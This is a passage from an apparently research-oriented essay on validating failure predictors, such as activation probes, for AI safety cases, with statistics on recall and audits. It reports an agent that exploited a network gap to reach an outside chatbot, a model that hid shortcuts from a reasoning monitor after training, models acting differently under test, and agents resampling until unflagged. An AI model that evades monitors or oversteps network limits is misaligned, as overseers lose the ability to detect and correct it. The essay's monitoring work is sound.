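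They used such pairs to train a predictor of success with and without the fresh look, and intervened only where it predicted a better chance of success with the fresh look. Over 300 new runs, this raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs that would have failed and ruining two that would have succeeded. Intervening about as often, but based only on detected signs of wrong information, rescued six runs and ruined none. The one-percentage-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports measuring rescues and harms separately, but doesn't yet show that predicting them works better than predicting errors.

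## What a safety case would need from a failure predictor

At least one published safety case already relies on a failure predictor. It covers the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an experimental driver-assistance system that automatically brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the complete safety case and the program so that other researchers could reuse both.

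### A detector of unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians in images. It also has an out-of-distribution detector, which checks whether an input resembles the network's training data. The detector is a simple failure predictor, because a network is more likely to be wrong about inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Borg and colleagues base the safety argument on a careful specification of the design, then add the detector as further support, to catch errors while the system is running.

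Borg and colleagues' evidence follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases about machine learning. It has six stages: define the component's role in the vehicle, set its safety requirements, prepare the data, train the network, verify it, and test it inside the whole system. Together, these stages produced 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS requires verification data that had no influence on training and are separate from the data developers use for tests during development. Borg and colleagues also tested the braking in the simulator, because many safety problems don't appear in the network's results alone.

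The safety case was large even though it covered a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulated training data are particularly weak as a source of negative examples. This seriously limits a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because the strangest things on a real street are the ones nobody thought to simulate. Such a detector also gives no warning when the network gets a familiar-looking scene wrong.

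The draft car safety standard they used excludes deliberate attacks. A developer worried about deception can't exclude them, because the model itself may behave in ways that hide its failures.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggested that developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, borrow safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about this practice "nascent". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability makes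 models harder to analyse.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines already give failure predictors a role. According to a Chinese news report (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*), the guidelines call for monitoring with high recall for known types of misbehaviour, and for the training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it doesn't think it can yet prevent harm by training models to behave well.

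Activation probes are part of that monitoring. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), they are the first of four automated layers, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. If each layer examined only what the previous one flagged, no later layer would see a failure that the probes missed. If each of the four layers also flagged 95% of the failures it received, 81% of all failures would reach people.

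### Three claims about a score

A developer can claim that a score helps reviewers choose what to check, that it catches a stated share of failures, or that an unflagged output is safe to release. The developer might cite the same AUROC for all three claims, but the claims need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The score helps choose what to review | It finds more failures than simple baselines at the same budget | Reviewers waste time |
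| The score flags at least 95% of failures | A large set of independent failures, which people found without using the score | More failures reach users than the developer expects |
| No flag means low risk | Recall, the base rate, audits of unflagged outputs, and tests on new types of failure | Users rely on outputs that nobody has checked |

Gulati and Wunder's evidence on mathematics problems supports the modest claim about choosing what to review, at least for the models and datasets they tested. The claim is fairly safe to rely on, because if the predictor is no better than chance, the team is in effect checking at random.

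A claim about recall must be based on failures found without using the predictor. If a team inspects only flagged outputs and finds 80 failures, all 80 will have been flagged, so recall will appear to be 100% however many failures the predictor missed.

Claims about silence are the hardest to support. How far the absence of a flag lowers the risk depends on two of the measures from the confusion table:

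odds of failure without a flag = odds of failure before scoring × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

When a predictor with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate does not flag an output, the odds that the output will fail drop by a factor of about 20. If 30% of all outputs fail, about 2% of the unflagged ones still fail, which may be far too many. If one output in 10,000 fails, about five in a million unflagged outputs do. But even a useless predictor would leave a risk of only one in 10,000 in that case, so a low failure rate among unflagged outputs is not by itself evidence that the predictor works. A safety case should state the base rate of failure separately, because its argument no longer holds if that rate rises.

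The formula also assumes that the recall applies to every type of failure. Suppose a fifth of the failures in use are of a new type that the predictor never catches. Overall recall then falls from 95% to 76%, and the absence of a warning divides the odds of failure by about four instead of 20.

### A validation procedure

The order of the tests matters because a team may be tempted to change an earlier decision after seeing each result. In the example below, which uses invented figures, an agent edits payroll programs for many customers and submits 10,000 changes a month, of which 1% fail.

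#### 1. Fix the claim, the failure and the time of prediction

The team first writes down what it will test:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Outputs covered | Changes to payroll programs by one version of the agent |
| Failure | At least one wrong payment when the changed program recalculates last month's pay |
| Time of prediction | When the agent submits the change, before it affects any payment |
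| Claim | The predictor flags at least 95% of failing changes |
| Budget | Reviewers can inspect 5% of changes |
| Response | An engineer inspects each flagged change before release |

A vaguer definition of failure would leave room to choose the most flattering interpretation later. The choice can make a real difference, as it did when Lugoloobi and colleagues scored the same probes on single answers and on majority votes. This definition still misses some failures, because a change can produce correct pay for last month and fail at the end of the tax year. A safety case that uses this definition can't cover such failures.

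A failure predictor may use only information available when it makes its prediction. If it predicts when the agent submits a change, it can use the agent's finished code but not a customer's later complaint.

#### 2. Split by task, source and model version

If the agent attempts each task ten times, all ten attempts should go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the predictor can score well on the test set by recognising tasks from training. The same applies to attempts from the same source, such as a customer or code repository, since each source has its own style. Model versions need separate treatment because an update can change how the activations encode the same information.

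Teams often lack the data to hold out tasks, customers and model versions all at once. They can run a separate test for each and learn which change reduces the predictor's performance most. The cases in the final test should be at least as unfamiliar to the predictor as those it will face in use. For example, if the agent will work for new customers, a test on new tasks from existing customers is too easy.

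The team also needs three datasets, much like the three in AMLAS: one to train the predictor, one to choose its layer and threshold, and one to test the result. The team should use the test set only once.

#### 3. Compare with baselines that see no activations

Useful baselines for the payroll agent include the length of the change, a classifier that reads the task description, the agent's token probabilities and its own assessment of its work. At least one of them should train on the same labels as the probe, so that the comparison isolates the value of the activations. If the predictor will choose between attempts at the same task, the team also needs the within-task AUROC.

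A claim about recall can be true even if the predictor doesn't beat a baseline. But if flagging long changes catches 95% of failures within the budget, the team should probably use that rule instead, because it is easier to inspect and will still work the same way after an update that scrambles the activations. Comparing the predictor with baselines also gives a clue about what it has learned, and so about when it will stop working.

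#### 4. Test at the real base rate and budget

At a base rate of 1%, 100 of the 10,000 changes each month fail, and reviewers can inspect 500. To flag 95 of the failures within that budget, the predictor can raise at most 405 false alarms on the 9,900 sound changes, a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. At that rate, 19% of the changes reviewers inspect would be failing ones.

The review budget can also make the claim impossible to meet. If the base rate rises to 6%, there are 600 failing changes but only 500 reviews, so recall can't exceed 83% even with a perfect ranking. The safety case therefore has to state the highest base rate it covers and what happens when there are more flags than reviewers can handle. Holding the extra changes back is safe but slow, while releasing them without review means missing any failures among them.

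A random sample from real use is the best source for the base rate and the false-alarm rate, but it rarely contains enough failures to measure recall. At one failure in 10,000 outputs, a team would have to label about 590,000 outputs to find 59 failures. Developers will usually have to add failures from other sources, such as old incidents or deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and then argue that these resemble the failures in real use. That argument is weak for deception, because instructed lies can be much easier to detect than spontaneous ones.

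#### 5. Bound the misses

Suppose the predictor catches every failure in the final test. That doesn't mean that it never misses one. If its true miss rate is m and the failures are independent, the chance that it catches all n is:

(1 − m)^n

With m at 5%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.85%. So if a predictor catches 59 failures out of 59, the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To say the same for a miss rate below 1%, the team needs 299 failures without a miss. When the predictor misses none, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about three divided by the number of failures.

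Each miss makes the required number larger:

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose a column before it starts. If it plans to test on 59 failures, sees one miss and then adds 34 more to reach 93, it gets two chances to pass. A predictor with a true miss rate of 5% would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time, so the confidence is about 92%. If the team adjusts the predictor to catch the failure it missed, it needs an entirely new set of failures.

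The smallest test is also a poor choice for an honest developer with a good predictor. A predictor that catches 98% of failures has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 failures in the test. A larger test that allows a few misses gives it a better chance of passing.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the failures are independent. Suppose the team has 60 failures, ten from each of six tasks, and the predictor always catches either all the failures on a task or none of them. The test then contains only six independent results. If the predictor catches all 60 failures, the team can rule out miss rates above 39% with 95% confidence, whereas 60 independent results would rule out miss rates above 5%.

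The bound is also a percentage of failures, not of all outputs. If the payroll agent submits a million changes and 1% fail, a miss rate just below 5% lets almost 500 failing changes through. The team can test directly whether unflagged changes are safe by auditing a random sample of them. If it finds no failures in 2,995 unflagged changes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of them fail, as long as the auditors recognise every failure they see. If the auditors recognise only half of the failures, that limit doubles to 0.2%.

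Testing cannot establish very strong reliability claims. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using flight-control software as one of their examples. A common target for an airliner's most critical functions is one failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. They also considered other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar systems, and concluded that it could not make up for what testing could not show.

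They show that if a system has run for some time without a failure, and nobody had a strong opinion about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. Much the same is true of the predictor. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, and the predictor catches 59 failures in a row, the chance that it will catch all of the next 59 is 60/119, or 50.4%.

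Most failure predictors don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. A wrong payroll change, for example, is expensive but reversible. But no feasible number of test cases can justify relying on a probe alone to guard against an act that a developer must never allow, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

#### 6. Test under new conditions

The earlier evidence suggests testing the predictor with a new prompt format, very long inputs, conversations over several turns, a higher reasoning budget and an updated model. The safety case should report results separately for each condition. For example, a predictor that catches every failure under nine conditions and half of them under a tenth has an average recall of 95% if the conditions are equally common, but only 50% for a customer whose work falls entirely under the tenth.

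The bound also applies to each condition separately, so claiming 95% recall under each of ten conditions requires at least 59 failures in each, or 590 in total. Few teams will have that many. A team could reasonably make the claim for two or three conditions and keep the agent out of the others, much as Borg and colleagues limited SMIRK to a few driving conditions.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and whether test results hold outside the test. The risk for a probe is that failures in an obviously artificial test produce different activations from failures in real work. Replaying tasks from real use should reduce the difference, though it doesn't solve the shortage of failures.

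#### 7. Try the intervention

A flag prevents harm only if somebody recognises the failure and stops it in time:

share of failures prevented = recall × share that reviewers recognise × share stopped in time

If the predictor flags 95% of failing changes, engineers recognise 80% of those, and they stop 90% of what they recognise before any payment goes out, the system prevents 68% of the failures. A safety case that reported only the 95% recall would greatly exaggerate the protection.

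On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 the job didn't stop until 2.5 hours after that. A test of recall would still count this as a success, because the system detected the failure. OpenAI has since built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which shortens the last step but not the time people take to decide.

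The trial should compare flagged cases with and without the intervention, in a setting where failures do no harm. For the payroll agent, engineers could review copies of old changes mixed with sound ones, without knowing which are which. Counting the sound changes they reject is also worthwhile, because in experiments with agents on HotPotQA, interruptions ruined many runs that would have succeeded.

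#### 8. Decide what will trigger a new validation

The evidence describes one predictor on one version of a model in certain conditions. A safety case should name the changes that make it out of date:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any update to the model | The threshold, the recall test and a check on the intervention |
| New tools, prompt format or reasoning budget | The recall test under the new conditions |
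| An unexplained rise or fall in the number of flags | A random audit of flagged and unflagged outputs |
| A serious failure that the predictor missed | The recall test for that type of failure |
| Use of the score in training | Everything, with new failures |

Some of these triggers come from the argument's own assumptions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment, and such a list is a natural place to look for triggers. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines go further and require a plan for pausing all related training runs if somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case.

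Collecting enough failures takes time. If the payroll team audits a random 5% of changes, it labels 500 a month and finds about five failures. It would take a year to collect 59, and the developer may well replace the model before then. Defect researchers had the same problem when they waited years for bugs to be found. The team shouldn't carry the old recall figure over to the new model. Until it has enough failures from the new model, it can run that model on recorded tasks and grade the answers, and it can review more changes by hand.

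### Training on the monitored signal

Training can weaken a monitor even if nobody intends it to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

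If these are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, a monitor that caught every shortcut the model discussed openly would have had 89% recall before the penalty and 64% after. Anyone who looked only at the number of alarms would have thought the model was improving. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The incident concerned written reasoning, so it doesn't prove that activations would change in the same way. A model can leave out a sentence more easily than it can stop using information it needs. Still, if a developer rewards a model for a low probe score, the model can earn the reward by failing less or by failing in ways the probe doesn't detect, and the developer can't tell which from the score. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the work on misuse probes at Google DeepMind and similar ones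 at Anthropic doesn't address whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade them.

Software metrics have the same weakness. A programmer could have met Hewlett-Packard's limit of 16 on McCabe's number by splitting a module that scored 17 into two that scored nine each, without fixing any faults.

Even without any training, a team can spoil a predictor by using it to select outputs. Suppose the payroll agent keeps writing new versions of a change until one gets no flag. If the predictor catches each failing version with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten failing versions gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. On tasks that the agent can't do, recall therefore falls from 95% per version to about 60% per task over ten versions.

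Training may change the signal that a failure predictor relies on. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping at least one predictor out of training, selection and tuning. The safety case should also list every use of a predictor's score, including informal ones such as choosing between two versions of a model because one triggered fewer alarms. The best protection is probably a regular audit of randomly chosen outputs, because its results don't depend on that signal.

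### Who runs the tests

In defect prediction, reported performance has varied more with who ran the experiment than with which classifier they tested. Martin Shepperd, David Bowes and Tracy Hall (2014), in *Researcher Bias*, combined 600 results from 42 studies and found that the research group explained 31% of the variance in MCC, while the choice of classifier explained 1.3%.

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues replied in 2016 that research groups tend to reuse the same datasets and metrics, which makes the effect of the group hard to separate from the effect of its data. After they adjusted for this, the research group mattered less than the type of metric. Shepperd and colleagues answered that the reanalysis used only 21% of their data, and that in a larger subset the group still mattered more than the classifier.

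The dispute leaves the size of the effect uncertain, and neither side showed that anyone had acted dishonestly. But the two explanations call for different precautions. If researchers' choices cause the differences, someone else should run the final test, preferably without knowing which outputs failed. If shared data cause them, even an independent team will repeat the flaws in the developer's test set if it reuses that set. Outside evaluators should therefore collect at least some of the failures themselves. This seems especially important for deception probes, because many studies of them use the same few scenarios.

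AI developers have begun to have other people check their safety arguments. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, with reviews by an internal team and METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's decisions didn't depend on the report, because the company had already judged that the model was below the relevant capability threshold. OpenAI's new guidelines require a colleague to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent report, and any senior leader who reviews the argument can veto the training run.

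OpenAI also announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. For a failure predictor, an agreement like this should at least guarantee that the assessors can publish the number of failures it missed. If a claim in the safety case rested on finding no missed failures among 59, and an outside team found three, readers would need to know that the claim had been refuted, even if the details stayed secret.
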